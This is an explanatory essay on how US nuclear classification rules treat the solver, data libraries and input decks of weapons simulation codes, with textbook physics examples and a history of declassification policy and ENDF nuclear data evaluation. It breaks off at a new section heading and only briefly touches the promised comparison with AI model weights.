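# Which parts of a nuclear weapons code are classified, and what the equivalent split would be for AI models

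## The parts of a weapons simulation and how nuclear information is classified

A nuclear weapons code is a computer program that simulates how a nuclear weapon behaves. Scientists at US weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos use these codes to design weapons and maintain existing ones. The program itself, called the solver, solves the physics equations. Like most simulation software, it also needs other files, including a data library, which holds the properties of materials, and an input deck, which describes the object to simulate.

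The common summary of American nuclear secrecy, that the algorithms are open, the nuclear data are public and only the designs are secret, is roughly right but omits that the US government has also classified the source code of weapons programs. An AI model also has separate parts, which include its architecture (the layout of the neural network), its training data and its weights (the numbers that training sets). Anyone who wants to follow the nuclear precedent by keeping one part secret and publishing the rest needs to know that the nuclear rules classify information, and classify files only because of the information they contain.

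### Solver, data library and input deck

A criminal case put plain definitions of the three parts on the public record. In 1999 a federal grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, over his handling of weapons-code files. The indictment, *United States of America vs. Wen Ho Lee*, filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico, includes a glossary of terms used in the laboratory's weapons design division. The definitions are ordinary computational physics, although prosecutors had reason to stress how sensitive the files were.

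The glossary defines source code as the human-readable instructions for a calculation that simulates a physical event. In a weapons code, the source code contains "physics packages" for processes such as hydrodynamics (how material flows under pressure), radiation transport and neutron transport. Data files hold the properties of materials at different temperatures and densities. They include equations of state (a material's pressure and energy at each temperature and density), neutron cross sections (the likelihood that a material interacts with a neutron of a given energy) and opacities (the likelihood that a material absorbs radiation). The input deck describes the particular weapon, typically its exact dimensions, its materials and their condition before detonation.

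The division of labour is easier to see on a problem with nothing secret in it. Textbooks on gas dynamics use a test called Sod's shock tube. A closed tube of air has a thin wall across the middle, and the air on the left has ten times the pressure and eight times the density of the air on the right. The wall vanishes. An input deck for this, in scaled units, needs only a few lines:

```
tube:        length 1.0, divided into 100 cells
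left half:   air, at rest, density 1.0,   pressure 1.0
right half:  air, at rest, density 0.125, pressure 0.1
stop at:     time 0.2
```

The solver reads the deck and fills each of the 100 cells with a density, a velocity and an energy. Its equations are conservation laws for mass, momentum and energy, so whatever leaves one cell has to turn up in the next. To compute how much crosses each boundary the solver needs the pressure in every cell, and the conservation laws do not supply it, because pressure depends on what the material is. Here the library comes in. The solver passes it a density and an energy and receives a pressure. For air at moderate temperatures the library entry can be a single formula,

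$$p = (\gamma - 1)\,\rho\, e, \qquad \gamma = 1.4,$$

where ρ is the density and e the internal energy per unit mass. Many materials have no formula this tidy, and for those the library holds a table and the solver interpolates between its entries. With the pressures known, the solver moves mass, momentum and energy across the cell boundaries for one short time step, looks up the new pressures, and repeats until the clock reaches 0.2.

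The output lists the density, velocity and pressure in each cell. A plot shows a shock wave moving to the right into the thin air, an expansion wave spreading to the left, and moving gas between them at a pressure of about 0.30. A reactor calculation has the same parts. Its deck describes fuel rods and water, its solver tracks neutrons, and its library supplies cross sections, for instance from the Evaluated Nuclear Data File (ENDF), the public US library of recommended nuclear reaction data.

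Details of a particular tube can appear in the output as well as in the deck. The common summary sounds right because the user simulates a different tube by editing the deck, not the solver or the library, so everything particular to one object seems to be in the deck. But at time 0.2 neither wave has reached the ends of the tube, so the outermost cells in the output still hold the starting pressures and densities. Someone who had never seen the deck could recover most of it from the results.

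### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapon information is covered by its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under a category called Restricted Data. It includes "all data" about how to design, make or use atomic weapons, how to produce special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and how to get energy from that material. Data stay in this category until the government declassifies them or moves them to another category. The Act gives the Department of Energy (DOE) authority over Restricted Data across the whole government, according to the department's final rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The working rules are in Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

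Restricted Data has three levels, based on the harm that officials expect from a leak. Top Secret is for information vital to national security whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage". Secret is for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage. Confidential, the lowest level, is for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".

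Most other classified information in the United States is called National Security Information and is classified under an executive order, a directive from the President. The current order is number 13526, issued in 2009. The classification levels have the same names as those for Restricted Data, but the rules differ, and Sinkula (2018) compares them in *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*. Under the executive order, information is classified only when an authorized official decides to classify it, and it must belong to the government, come from work for the government or be under its control. Nearly every body in the executive branch has officials with that power. The Act itself classifies Restricted Data from its inception, and the category can include even information that private persons generate. DOE alone owns Restricted Data. National Security Information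 has a date or event set for its release, while Restricted Data stays classified until someone with authority acts to release it.

Read alone, "all data" would cover an undergraduate lecture on fission, but Part 1045 narrows it a good deal. To classify new information as Restricted Data, the Director of DOE's Office of Classification must find that it falls under the definition and that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The Director weighs, among other things, whether knowledgeable observers already know the information, whether it would significantly help an adversary or a terrorist towards a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. The Director may not classify the information if significant doubt remains about the need to do so. Until the Director rules, though, holders must presume that new information within the definition is Restricted Data.

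The regulation also gives the Director presumptions to start from. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed to be Restricted Data, whether the weapon is in service or retired, and mathematics and theoretical and experimental physics are presumed to be unclassified. This resembles "secret designs, open algorithms", which is probably much of the reason that summary seems plausible. However, the lists are organized by subject and have no entry for source code, data libraries or input decks. Each presumption also holds only "generally", so it is open to argument.

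### Information and the files that hold it

Part 1045 distinguishes information from matter. Information means facts, data or knowledge, and matter is the physical or electronic medium that contains it, such as paper, email or a file on a disk. Matter is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information, so a reviewer marks a file only because of what a reader could learn from it.

A file can reveal a secret by containing it, as the deck contains the pressures in the tube, or by letting a reader infer it. If the shock tube had run long enough for the waves to reach both ends, the starting pressures would no longer appear anywhere in the output, but a physicist with the solver could still try starting values until the results matched.

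Every part of a simulation falls within this scheme, because Sinkula's definition of a document covers "automatic data processing input, memory, program or output information". That includes the deck, the solver and the results. When a classified computer system produces output marked as Restricted Data, someone with authority must review it, unless it is a finished product that has already passed review or a properly marked working paper.

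Los Alamos built the same distinction into its computers. In the period that the Lee indictment covers, the secure part of its network allowed both classified and unclassified work, so running a calculation there did not by itself make its results classified. A user could take an unclassified file into the secure part, compute with it and legitimately bring the unclassified results back out, once a person with the right clearance had verified that they contained nothing classified.

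DOE can therefore declassify in two ways. It can decide that a fact no longer needs protection, which declassifies that fact everywhere, or that a given file no longer contains or reveals any classified fact, which declassifies only that file. Under Part 1045, unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything, and a person with access to Restricted Data who copies potentially classified material from the open literature into a new document must submit the document for review. A fact on a public website can thus still be classified, and so can a file assembled entirely from public sources.

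### A derivative classifier's decision

The Director decides what is Restricted Data. DOE then writes the decisions into classification guides, official lists of topics that state which information is classified, and at what level and category. Derivative classifiers apply the guides to documents. At Los Alamos, according to Sinkula, they are almost always senior staff with expertise in a relevant physical science or engineering field, and they take a test before appointment and another every two years.

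Suppose a physicist brings a classifier an input deck. The classifier first checks that the subject falls within their expertise and written authority, and passes the deck on if it does not. If the deck might contain another agency's secrets, the classifier needs that agency's guide or a joint one. The classifier then reads the deck for content. Sinkula tells classifiers to consider how people use the item, what a reader could infer from it, and whether it forms a classified association with other information. The shock-tube deck contains the length of a tube and the state of some air, while a deck for a real weapon would contain the weapon's dimensions.

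Next the classifier looks for a guide topic that describes the same information "in substance", which Sinkula warns can require difficult judgments. If two topics fit equally well but give different levels, the stricter one applies until somebody clarifies the guidance. If no topic fits, the information is not automatically unclassified, and the classifier must send the question to the Director. The Director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information and 90 days to report a new determination. In the meantime, the holder must protect the file as at least Secret Restricted Data.

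The topic determines a document's level and category. If a document matches several topics, the classifier separately picks the highest level and the highest category among them. In Sinkula's example, a document with some Secret National Security Information and some Confidential Restricted Data is marked Secret Restricted Data, although it contains no Secret Restricted Data. Marking individual paragraphs is optional for Restricted Data, so the mark on a large file gives the highest level and category in it but may not show which lines they came from.

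The last step is to mark the deck. The classification level goes at the top and bottom of the page, which also carries the classifier's name, the title and date of the guide, and a warning that cites the Atomic Energy Act. An unclassified deck needs no classification marking, but the classifier still considers lesser controls for sensitive nuclear information. Being unclassified does not clear the deck for publication, because technical material in a potentially classified subject area goes through a separate review by the laboratory's Classification Office before release. Computer codes are also subject to further DOE requirements.

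Only derivative classifiers may possess and use the classification guides, though other staff can use extracts to raise awareness. The public can read the regulation and, when a case reaches court, see the classification marks on particular files, but it mostly cannot see the guide topics that connect the two.

### Whether the rules have changed since 2018

The Los Alamos handbook dates from February 2018, ten months before DOE issued the present version of Part 1045, but its definitions of association and compilation match the regulation's almost word for word. DOE amended Part 1045 in June and November 2023. The amendment notes appear in the definitions, the duties of officials, the presumptions and the appeals procedure, among other places, but not in the criteria for new Restricted Data or the rules for derivative classification.

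DOE nearly set an expiry date for Part 1045 in 2026. An executive order of April 2025 had told the department to attach expiry dates to many of its regulations, and in May 2026 it published a direct final rule, Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), that would have added them to 28 parts of Title 10. Most of those parts would have lapsed after one year unless DOE extended them. Part 1045 was among the few given five years because they bear on the protection of personnel, facilities, materials and information. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that DOE withdrew the rule on July 9, 2026, after adverse comments. But DOE had also proposed identical revisions through the ordinary procedure on the day it issued the rule, and that proposal was still pending in July, so Part 1045 may still get an expiry date. The Code of Federal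 Regulations of July 13 had no expiry date for Part 1045, and the definitions given above are those in the August 6 version.

DOE Order 475.2B, the internal directive that binds the department and its contractors, is older than the regulation. The department approved this version, Nelson-Burns's *DOE O 475.2B, Identifying Classified Information* (2014), in October 2014, and its directives site still listed it as current in July 2024. The department was hosting the text (Department of Energy, *Identifying Classified Information*, 2014) in July 2026, but that is weaker evidence that the order remains in force than a listing as current would be.

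### Association, compilation and the Keystone Principle

So far a secret has been a fact that sits somewhere in particular. Part 1045 also provides for secrets that do not.

Classification by association applies when separate facts reveal more together than apart. Two unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, can make a classified statement, and two classified facts can make one that warrants a higher classification level. A derivative classifier may classify by association, but Sinkula adds that the decision must rest on a topic already in a classification guide. If the document has paragraph markings, each paragraph that contributes to the association takes the level of the whole association.

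Classification by compilation applies to a large number of often similar items that are each harmless but can merit classification together because their selection, arrangement or completeness adds value. Unless a guide topic covers the compilation, the Director, not a derivative classifier, decides whether it is Restricted Data. Nobody may mark such a document paragraph by paragraph, which makes sense because no single paragraph is classified on its own. The document must also carry a statement that classifiers may not use it as a source for classifying anything else.

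Sinkula adds a corollary to the association rule, the "Keystone Principle": "classified information must not be subdivided into components that are all unclassified". Suppose the secret is the number 42, and someone writes 17 in one file, 25 in another, and an instruction to add them in a third. No single file reveals the number, but under the association rule the three together are classified. Under the Keystone Principle, at least one of the files must also be classified on its own. Part 1045 has no equivalent provision, so the explicit ban rests on a single laboratory's handbook. The logic is still hard to avoid, because if DOE allowed such divisions, the association rule would protect only secrets that nobody had divided.

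Part 1045 does encourage one kind of split. The author should move the Restricted Data into a classified addendum and leave the main document open when it is important to give the public as much as possible or to simplify handling. The addendum then holds the whole secret, and the main document neither contains nor reveals it. The forbidden division, as in the example of the number 42, leaves the whole secret spread across files presented as open.

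A simulation can be lawfully split into an open solver, an open library and a secret deck if the deck contains everything classified about the object. The shock tube meets this condition because, without the deck, only a general gas program and a formula for air remain, and neither contains the two starting pressures. The output must be kept secret along with the deck. The Keystone Principle forbids dividing a classified deck into files of shapes, materials and starting conditions and then calling all three unclassified because none describes a weapon by itself.

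The parts of the code that were supposed to be open may also reveal classified information. Programmers often adjust numbers inside a solver until its results agree with experiments, and these calibration constants stay in the source code after the input deck is removed. Constants fitted to shock tube experiments would reveal something about air. The glossary in the Lee indictment describes the source codes for thermonuclear weapons as simulating events that "closely resemble test data from past nuclear weapons tests". If programmers achieved that resemblance by fitting constants to the tests, the source code might reveal something about the tests, and a derivative classifier would have to treat the solver like any other file that may contain or reveal Restricted Data.

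## Solvers and source code

Most of the physics algorithms in a weapons code are open. The equations and numerical methods appear in textbooks, and some of the code's working parts can be general-purpose software that anyone may download. The complete code, which combines these methods to design weapons, is classified, as are the calibration constants that programmers have fitted to nuclear tests.

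### Equations and numerical methods

At the end of the Second World War, the US government treated practically all its atomic research as secret, including the mathematics. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked the physicist Richard Tolman to work out what could be released. Tolman's committee produced a guide that Groves published in March 1946, five months before the first Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001) reproduces the guide's entries, one of which released "methods of applied mathematics and computation if illustrated on declassified subjects". The examples include shock hydrodynamics, the integration of partial differential equations, general diffusion theory and the general theory of blast, which together cover nearly everything in the shock-tube solver.

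Under that entry's condition on illustrations, a physicist could publish a scheme for following shock waves and demonstrate it on a tube of air, but not on a bomb. Officials revised the guide in 1948, after a conference with Britain and Canada, and stated the condition more generally. Pure and applied mathematics, including computational methods, was now open unless it revealed information classified for other reasons.

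The 1948 guide also released theoretical methods for calculating how neutrons spread and slow down in a stationary material, which is the basic problem of reactor physics. It warned authors to keep measured constants out of their papers and not to make the ranges of values in their worked examples too narrow. A narrow range can reveal almost as much as the number itself. For example, a reader who learns that a constant lies between 4.1 and 4.3 more or less knows its value. The warning concerned reactors, not weapons codes, but it shows that within two years of releasing the first methods, officials were already treating an equation separately from the measured numbers that make it useful.

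The best official explanation of why the equations are open came half a century later, in the Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997). The group, chaired by Albert Narath, distinguished human decisions such as military plans, which an adversary can get only through a spy or a leak, from facts of nature, which any skilled investigator can find independently. It saw little value in trying to protect science that journals have already published. But it added that the details of how to use that science may still be protectable, because there can be several ways to reach a goal and an outsider may spend years on the wrong one. Conservation of momentum is clearly a fact of nature, while a particular way of combining approximations so that a weapons calculation comes out right is closer to a technique.

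### The public list of topics on codes

The department also has a public list that sets unclassified weapon topics beside related classified ones. It probably dates from the mid-1990s. It treats the number, names and dates of all US nuclear tests as unclassified, and the department first disclosed in December 1993 that it had kept a fifth of them secret. These are the entries that bear on solvers:

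| Subject | Unclassified | Classified |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrodynamics and radiation transport | Basic theory, when not applied to the design of nuclear explosives | Work that reveals a weapon-design interest or is important to weapon design |
| Instabilities where two fluids meet | General analytical theory | Methods of calculating how materials mix in weapons, and the calculations |
| Transport theory, methods and codes | Generally open | Transport codes authoritatively identified as used or useful for weapon design |
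| Computational techniques | Techniques not associated with weapon design | All descriptions, except the name, of codes developed or used for weapon design |
| Identity of codes | Names of codes used for weapon design | The fact that an unclassified code is used or useful for weapon design |
| Codes and their results | Codes from unclassified programmes, if the results reveal nothing classified | Codes or results that reveal classified material properties or design information |

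As the common summary suggests, the entries on theory treat a subject as open until somebody applies it to a weapon. The Department of Energy listed this among the established practices its reviewers should keep in mind: general knowledge of a material, process or design may be unclassified while the same knowledge applied to a specific weapon is classified.

The entries on codes go further than the general rules, which classify a file because of what it contains or reveals. The entry on descriptions depends on what the code is for. Read literally, it covers the statement that a particular weapons code conserves mass, although every code of this type does. The list does allow the statement that some unspecified weapons codes use hydrodynamics in several dimensions, radiation transport and thermonuclear fusion. An official could also name a particular weapons code, but could not say what it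 does.

The entry on usefulness is stranger still. Suppose a university group publishes a program for neutron transport, and weapon designers find that it works well on their problems. The fact that they find it useful is classified, even though the program is still on the university's website, unchanged.

A likely reason is that the designers' approval would reveal which programs work well. A government starting a weapons programme could collect dozens of publicly available transport programs, but it would need time to find out which to trust. Experienced designers could tell it in one sentence. The Department of Energy's 1997 report lists "information confirming the technical merits of various approaches to nuclear weapon development" among the things that need close guarding. The 1946 guide had a similar rule for laboratory instruments. Scientists could publish the design of a radiation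 counter, but they could not disclose why the project had developed it until the application itself became unclassified.

Staff with security clearances must also follow a "no comment" policy. According to Sinkula in the Los Alamos handbook, when classified information appears in the open literature, they may not confirm or deny its accuracy, technical merit or classification status. Someone outside the laboratories can therefore read a great deal about algorithms and still not know which ones matter for weapons.

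### Open libraries and stand-in programs

The entry on codes from unclassified programmes allows the laboratories to publish some software. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons as Los Alamos does, has released a small program called LULESH. It is a proxy application, a stand-in that makes a computer do the same kind of work as a large simulation. Processor designers and computer scientists can rewrite it for a new machine, then measure how fast it runs and where memory access slows it down. Much of what they learn should apply to larger hydrodynamics codes that they have never seen.

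LULESH solves one problem, the Sedov blast. A quantity of energy E appears at a single point in a uniform cold gas of density ρ, and a spherical shock wave runs outwards. The radius of the shock at time t is

$$R(t) = \xi \left(\frac{E\,t^2}{\rho}\right)^{1/5},$$

where ξ is a pure number close to 1 that follows from the equations of gas dynamics. When the time doubles, the radius grows by a factor of 2 to the power 2/5, or about 32 percent. Anyone can compare the program's output with this formula, so nobody needs an experiment to find out whether the program is right. That makes it easy to publish. There is no real object in it and no measurement that its authors had to match.

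Livermore's library MFEM is open source for a slightly different reason. It helps programmers use the finite element method, which divides an object into many small pieces and approximates the solution in each piece by a simple function. The library provides the pieces and functions, and users add their own equations, such as one for heat in an engine block or one for an electromagnetic field. Since the library doesn't contain the users' problems, a reader of its source code learns about finite elements but not what any particular user did with them.

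An open library stays public when a laboratory builds it into a classified program, and a classifier judges the combined program separately. Changes that a programmer makes to a public library while working on a weapons problem need more care, because they may be general improvements or may make sense only for that problem. At Los Alamos, the Classification Office puts such work through its usual review before release, unless the laboratory has already designated the subject unclassified. The laboratory also gives each code its own number as part of its special release process for software. Even an unclassified code may be subject to export control, which involves a separate review that Sinkula notes derivative classifiers have no authority to perform.

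The 1997 review group had given reasons for this sort of openness before Livermore released either program. It observed that many research centres by then had computers and simulations comparable to those of the weapons laboratories, and that researchers without clearances could help improve and verify the methods in codes useful for weapon design. It also argued that, with no more nuclear tests, confidence in the weapons would depend on good scientists willing to spend their careers at the laboratories, and that scientists would be more willing to do so if their colleagues outside could read and recognize their work.

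### How test results get into source code

Proxy applications do not need measurements because their problems have exact answers, which most real problems lack. A solver divides space into cells of finite size, leaves out some physical effects and uses imperfect material data, so its results differ from those of experiments. Programmers often correct for the difference with calibration constants.

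The shock tube shows how such a constant can contain secret information. With the textbook equations, the shock starts in the middle of the tube, at position 0.50, and reaches about 0.85 by time 0.2. In a real tube, friction with the walls slows the gas, and a laboratory might measure the shock at 0.83 instead. Because the solver doesn't include friction, a programmer might add a drag term with an adjustable constant k and try different values until the computed position matched the measurement. If k = 0.04 gave 0.83, for example, the programmer would leave that value in the source code.

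The laboratory then keeps its measurements secret and publishes the solver. Anyone can run the solver on the textbook input deck and get 0.83, the secret measurement of the shock position. The deck does not contain this value, but the solver reproduces it using the number 0.04, which does not look like a shock position on its own.

Real calibration can reveal less or more than this example suggests. A constant fitted to ten experiments is a compromise, and nobody can recover all ten results from it exactly. Somebody could recover much more from a code with many constants. The constant also compensates for errors unrelated to friction. A solver with 100 cells smears the shock over several of them, and part of the 0.04 may be correcting for that. The best value would probably be different in a solver with 1,000 cells. Somebody who copied only the number 0.04 into another program might therefore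 gain very little. The constant reveals most together with the solver for which the programmer chose it, which is an argument for looking at the code as a whole.

The Department of Energy's 1997 report indicates that weapons codes do have this problem. It calls a code "normalized" if programmers have adjusted it to nuclear test data, and it makes normalization a reason to classify a new code. It also says that the laboratories must closely guard the test data and information on how they use those data to validate models. The group had the same worry about tables of material properties.

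Another country could in theory obtain nuclear test data independently, but only by exploding nuclear devices and measuring the results. The review group concluded that information obtained in such "unusual and exotic ways" may be very protectable for long periods. The general argument for openness, that others will find the facts anyway, is therefore much weaker for a constant fitted to a test than for the equation that contains it.

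The public record doesn't show how much test information anyone could recover from a given weapons code. The group's detailed work on codes is in an appendix classified as Secret Restricted Data, and the public version gives only the conclusion and a short reason for it. That is enough to establish that the laboratories normalized some codes to tests, but not that every classified code contains many test results.

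### Should the whole code be classified?

The 1997 report is the fullest public statement of policy on complete codes. The department had asked Narath in February 1995 to review everything it classified, as part of an openness drive after the Cold War, and the group recommended declassification actions on 62 topics. The policy on codes, it noted, came from a time when only weapon designers had access to massive computers and could write sophisticated simulations. That time had passed. But the group did not propose to open the old codes: "Currently classified codes will remain classified." For new codes it set out four tests. A new code is classified if it

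- contains weapon design information;
- is normalized to nuclear test data or to other classified experiments;
- contains classified material properties; or
- uses, or shows references to, special methods or combinations of methods that are specific to weapons.

The four tests are much narrower than the public list, where a code's purpose was enough to classify every description of it. Under the tests, a weapon designer could write a new hydrodynamics code from general methods and it could be unclassified. It would become classified once somebody fitted it to data from a nuclear test, even if only a few constants changed.

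It is hard for outsiders to establish whether the tests are still in force, because the classification guides that would contain them are not public. An official web page archived in 2009 still listed "computer code activities" among the areas for which the Department of Energy issued classification guidance, and the Department of Energy (2022) counted 128 guides in all. There is also less public information about individual decisions than there once was. The 1997 review produced a large batch of declassifications, but the department reported in 2001 that new ones had become much less frequent. The next edition of its compilation of these decisions was the last. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*, the department marked that edition "Official Use Only" and released it only after the Federation, a research group that campaigns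 against excessive secrecy, filed a Freedom of Information Act request.

One argument for classifying a whole code is that the choice of methods can be sensitive even when each method is in a textbook. No solver includes all of physics, so its developers decide which effects to calculate carefully, which to approximate and which to ignore. If they used test results to make those decisions, a reader can infer from the code which effects turned out to matter. The review group applied classification by association to software when it described "certain combinations of methods and special techniques that require protection".

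The law also gives reviewers a reason for caution. Once the department has properly declassified Restricted Data, it cannot classify the same information again. The review group wanted Congress to change this and thought officials would be less timid about releasing information if they could reclassify it. Without that power, a reviewer who overlooks one fitted constant in a very long program cannot correct the mistake. A harmless program kept secret can still be released the next year, so a careful reviewer would rather err towards secrecy.

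The main argument against classifying a whole code is that it is mostly ordinary physics. If the conservation laws and the routines for dividing space into cells have been public since the 1940s, marking the whole program as classified restricts a lot of public knowledge to protect a small part that is not public. The review group recognized the same problem in documents that carry a single mark and recommended that authors mark or separate the parts of all new Restricted Data documents. Such marking was still optional in 2018.

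The Classification Policy Study of July 1992, an earlier review that the Department of Energy (1993) sent out the following year, drew on more than 200 interviews with people inside and outside the weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) thought it might be the most thoughtful and self-critical assessment of classification policy by any government agency. Many interviewees believed that the department classified considerably too much, although they did not agree on what it should release. This is some evidence about the system as a whole but rather weak evidence about codes, because a person who thinks waste inventories should be public, one of the study's own examples, could still want every line of a weapons code to stay classified.

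The rule that "Currently classified codes will remain classified" is the part of the 1997 policy that looks most like habit. It closely follows precedent, although a 1995 review by the National Academies had quoted with approval a presidential task group's advice that classification criteria should follow current requirements, not historical precedent. The rule still has some justification, because the old codes date from the years of nuclear testing. They are therefore the most likely to contain constants fitted to tests, and someone would have to read each code line by line to show that it contains none. With a new code, the programmers can keep track of what they put in from the start.

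They can also design the code to be easier to split. If the fitted constants are in a separate file, that file can be classified and the solver can be reviewed without it, much as an author can move the secrets in a report to a classified addendum. In the shock-tube example, the public solver would have a drag term with k left blank, and a user who set k to zero would get the textbook answer of 0.85. The split would protect the measurement, but a reader could still infer from the blank that friction was worth correcting for. That hint is harmless for air in a tube, but in a weapons code it might itself be classified, which is presumably why the fourth test covers references to special methods as well as the methods themselves.

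## Nuclear data, equations of state and opacities

Even a solver with no fitted constants of its own depends on the many fitted numbers in its data library. The common summary that this library is public is only partly right. The US government had released nearly all nuclear data, such as cross sections, by 1961. Officials have released data on equations of state and opacities a piece at a time, and some of the data for heavy elements still appear to be classified.

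### How evaluators make a nuclear data file

A solver that follows neutrons needs a cross section for every reaction at every neutron energy. Laboratories have measured only some of these, and their results often disagree. Specialists called evaluators turn the measurements into one recommended curve, with uncertainties, and the result is an evaluated nuclear data file.

Suppose two laboratories measure the same cross section at the same energy. One gets 2.00 with an uncertainty of 0.10, and the other gets 2.20 with an uncertainty of 0.05. A standard way to combine them gives each result a weight of one over its uncertainty squared:

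$$\sigma = \frac{2.00/0.10^2 + 2.20/0.05^2}{1/0.10^2 + 1/0.05^2} = 2.16,$$

with an uncertainty of about 0.045. The evaluator puts 2.16 in the file, although neither laboratory measured 2.16.

Where measurements are missing, evaluators rely on a model of the nucleus, with its parameters adjusted to fit the measurements that do exist. Nobre, Capote and colleagues (2025) describe this process for the current US library in *ENDF/B-VIII.1* and call most of the library's files "hand crafted". For example, the evaluators had no measurements of how often plutonium-239 captures a neutron over one range of energies, so they assigned an average value.

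Estimating the uncertainties also requires judgment. Many laboratories measure the number of neutrons released per fission by comparison with a standard, the isotope californium-252, so an error in the standard shifts all their results in the same direction. When experts raised the uncertainty of that standard from 0.13 to 0.42 percent, the uncertainties in the plutonium file also rose over much of the energy range.

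An evaluator uploads the finished file to a shared repository, where software checks it automatically and at least one other specialist reviews it. Much of the reviewing is unpaid. Nobre (2026), in *ENDF Library Update*, quotes one reviewer who could only do it at home in the evening. Other members of the collaboration then test the reviewed files against benchmark experiments on well-documented assemblies of nuclear material. Many of these assemblies just sustain a chain reaction, so k, the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the previous one, is 1. A calculation with good data should also give 1.

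If it doesn't, the evaluators sometimes change the data. For a plutonium benchmark called Jezebel, they raised the number of neutrons per fission by up to 0.1 percent over part of the energy range, so that k came out at exactly 1. The change was well within the uncertainty of about 0.5 percent. At low neutron energies, calculations for power reactors with heavily used fuel needed more neutrons per fission, while those for plutonium solutions needed fewer, so the evaluators compromised on a value 0.6 percent below the recommended international standard.

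Evaluators have used benchmarks to choose the recommended values but have left the stated uncertainties as they were, so the errors in calculated benchmarks are smaller than those uncertainties predict. For 140 benchmarks with low-enriched uranium, Nobre and colleagues find that the calculated results scatter by about 0.16 percent, while the uncertainties in the files predict 0.6 or 0.7 percent. Some users have complained that many of these adjustments are undocumented. In August 2021 the collaboration debated whether to adjust the whole library to benchmarks by a formal mathematical procedure, and more than two-thirds of those voting preferred not to.

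The public nuclear data therefore contain the same kind of adjustment as the drag constant in the shock-tube solver. The adjustment does no harm here because the benchmarks are unclassified, so working backwards from the data would reveal only what is already published.

### The current library and the people who make it

ENDF/B-VIII.1 came out on August 30, 2024 (Nobre, 2024, *ENDF Library Update*) and was still the latest version of ENDF in July 2026, according to the National Nuclear Data Center's *Evaluated Nuclear Data File (ENDF)* page. In January 2026 Nobre, who manages the library, was planning a first trial version of its successor, ENDF/B-IX.0, for the spring. The neutron part of VIII.1 covers 558 materials, and other parts cover radioactive decay, light, charged particles and the scattering of slow neutrons in solids and liquids.

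The Cross Section Evaluation Working Group (CSEWG) produces the library. It is a joint effort of national laboratories, industry and universities in the United States and Canada, according to the National Nuclear Data Center's *CSEWG Mission* page. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which does not design weapons, chairs it. *CSEWG 101* (Brown, 2024) reports about 200 members from 25 institutions and a founding year of 1966. The group's own history also records a first meeting in June 1966. Nobre and colleagues give 1968 as the founding year, but that is the year of the first library.

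The weapons laboratories contribute heavily to the library. Los Alamos and Livermore contributed substantially to the new plutonium-239 file, together with Oak Ridge National Laboratory and an international network. In 2024 Los Alamos staff chaired the committees for neutron data, for fission products and decay, and for uncertainties. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment is also a member. Brown writes that if you see something in the library, "at some point a sponsor somewhere wanted it." He lists Defense Programs, the part of the US government that pays for nuclear weapons work, as supporting five of the six kinds of activity behind the library.

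Nobre and colleagues explain that the repository cannot be public because of the nature of the sponsors who pay for much of the development. The public gets the finished files and a log of changes, but the reviewers' discussions stay within the collaboration. Los Alamos National Laboratory then processes the finished files for use in neutron-transport codes. Its *Lib81* (2025) supplies them at eight temperatures. Temperature matters because nuclei move faster in warmer material, and a neutron's chance of reacting depends on its speed relative to the nucleus.

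One earlier version, ENDF/B-V, was not openly distributed. The National Nuclear Data Center's *ENDF/B-V Evaluated Nuclear Data Library* page says that the Department of Energy restricted distribution for the first time with this version, in 1979, but gives no reason. A timeline in Nobre's 2024 talk labels it "classified". Restricted distribution seems the more likely description, because the government had declassified nearly all nuclear data by then and cannot legally reverse such decisions.

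### Equation-of-state and opacity tables

An equation-of-state table lists a material's pressure and energy at chosen densities and temperatures. Here is a very small one for an imaginary material, in imaginary units:

| Density | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressure 3, energy 4 | pressure 5, energy 7 |
| 2 | pressure 8, energy 5 | pressure 12, energy 8 |

Suppose the solver needs the pressure in a cell with density 1.5 and energy 6. The density is halfway between the two rows, so the solver averages them. At temperature 1 it gets pressure 5.5 and energy 4.5, and at temperature 2 it gets pressure 8.5 and energy 7.5. An energy of 6 is halfway between 4.5 and 7.5, so the temperature must be about 1.5 and the pressure about 7.0.

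The numbers in the table come from made-up formulas, p = ρ² + 2ρT for pressure and e = ρ + 3T for energy. The pressure formula gives 6.75, so interpolating between the entries produced an error of about 4 percent. Real tables have far more entries, and their makers space them more closely where the pressure changes quickly or where users need accuracy. The spacing can therefore reveal which conditions interested the makers, as could the narrow range of values that the 1948 guide warned authors about.

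An opacity table works in the same way, except that the solver looks up how strongly the material absorbs radiation. If the opacity is κ, the fraction of radiation that gets through a thickness x of material with density ρ is

$$e^{-\kappa\rho x}.$$

With κ = 2, ρ = 0.5 and x = 1, about 37 percent of the radiation gets through. If heating the material halves its opacity, the figure rises to about 61 percent. Since absorption also depends on wavelength, an opacity table gives either separate values for many wavelength bands or some kind of average over them.

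Both kinds of table contain mostly calculated values. To find a pressure experimentally, a laboratory can squeeze a sample and hold it there, which gives static data, or send a shock wave through it, which gives dynamic data. In a shock experiment, physicists measure the speed of the shock, U, and the speed of the material behind it, u. Conservation of momentum then gives the pressure as p = ρ₀Uu, where ρ₀ is the density before the shock arrived. Each shot gives only one point and a table can have thousands, so most entries come from a theoretical model fitted to the measured points. Opacity tables depend even more on theory, because hot, dense matter is hard to hold still and measure, so physicists mostly calculate what its atoms will absorb.

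Such a table is therefore harder to classify than a measurement. It may be based on an open model, open experiments and one classified experiment. The classified experiment will most affect the entries closest to the conditions it tested, and its effect on the others may be negligible.

### What officials released, and when

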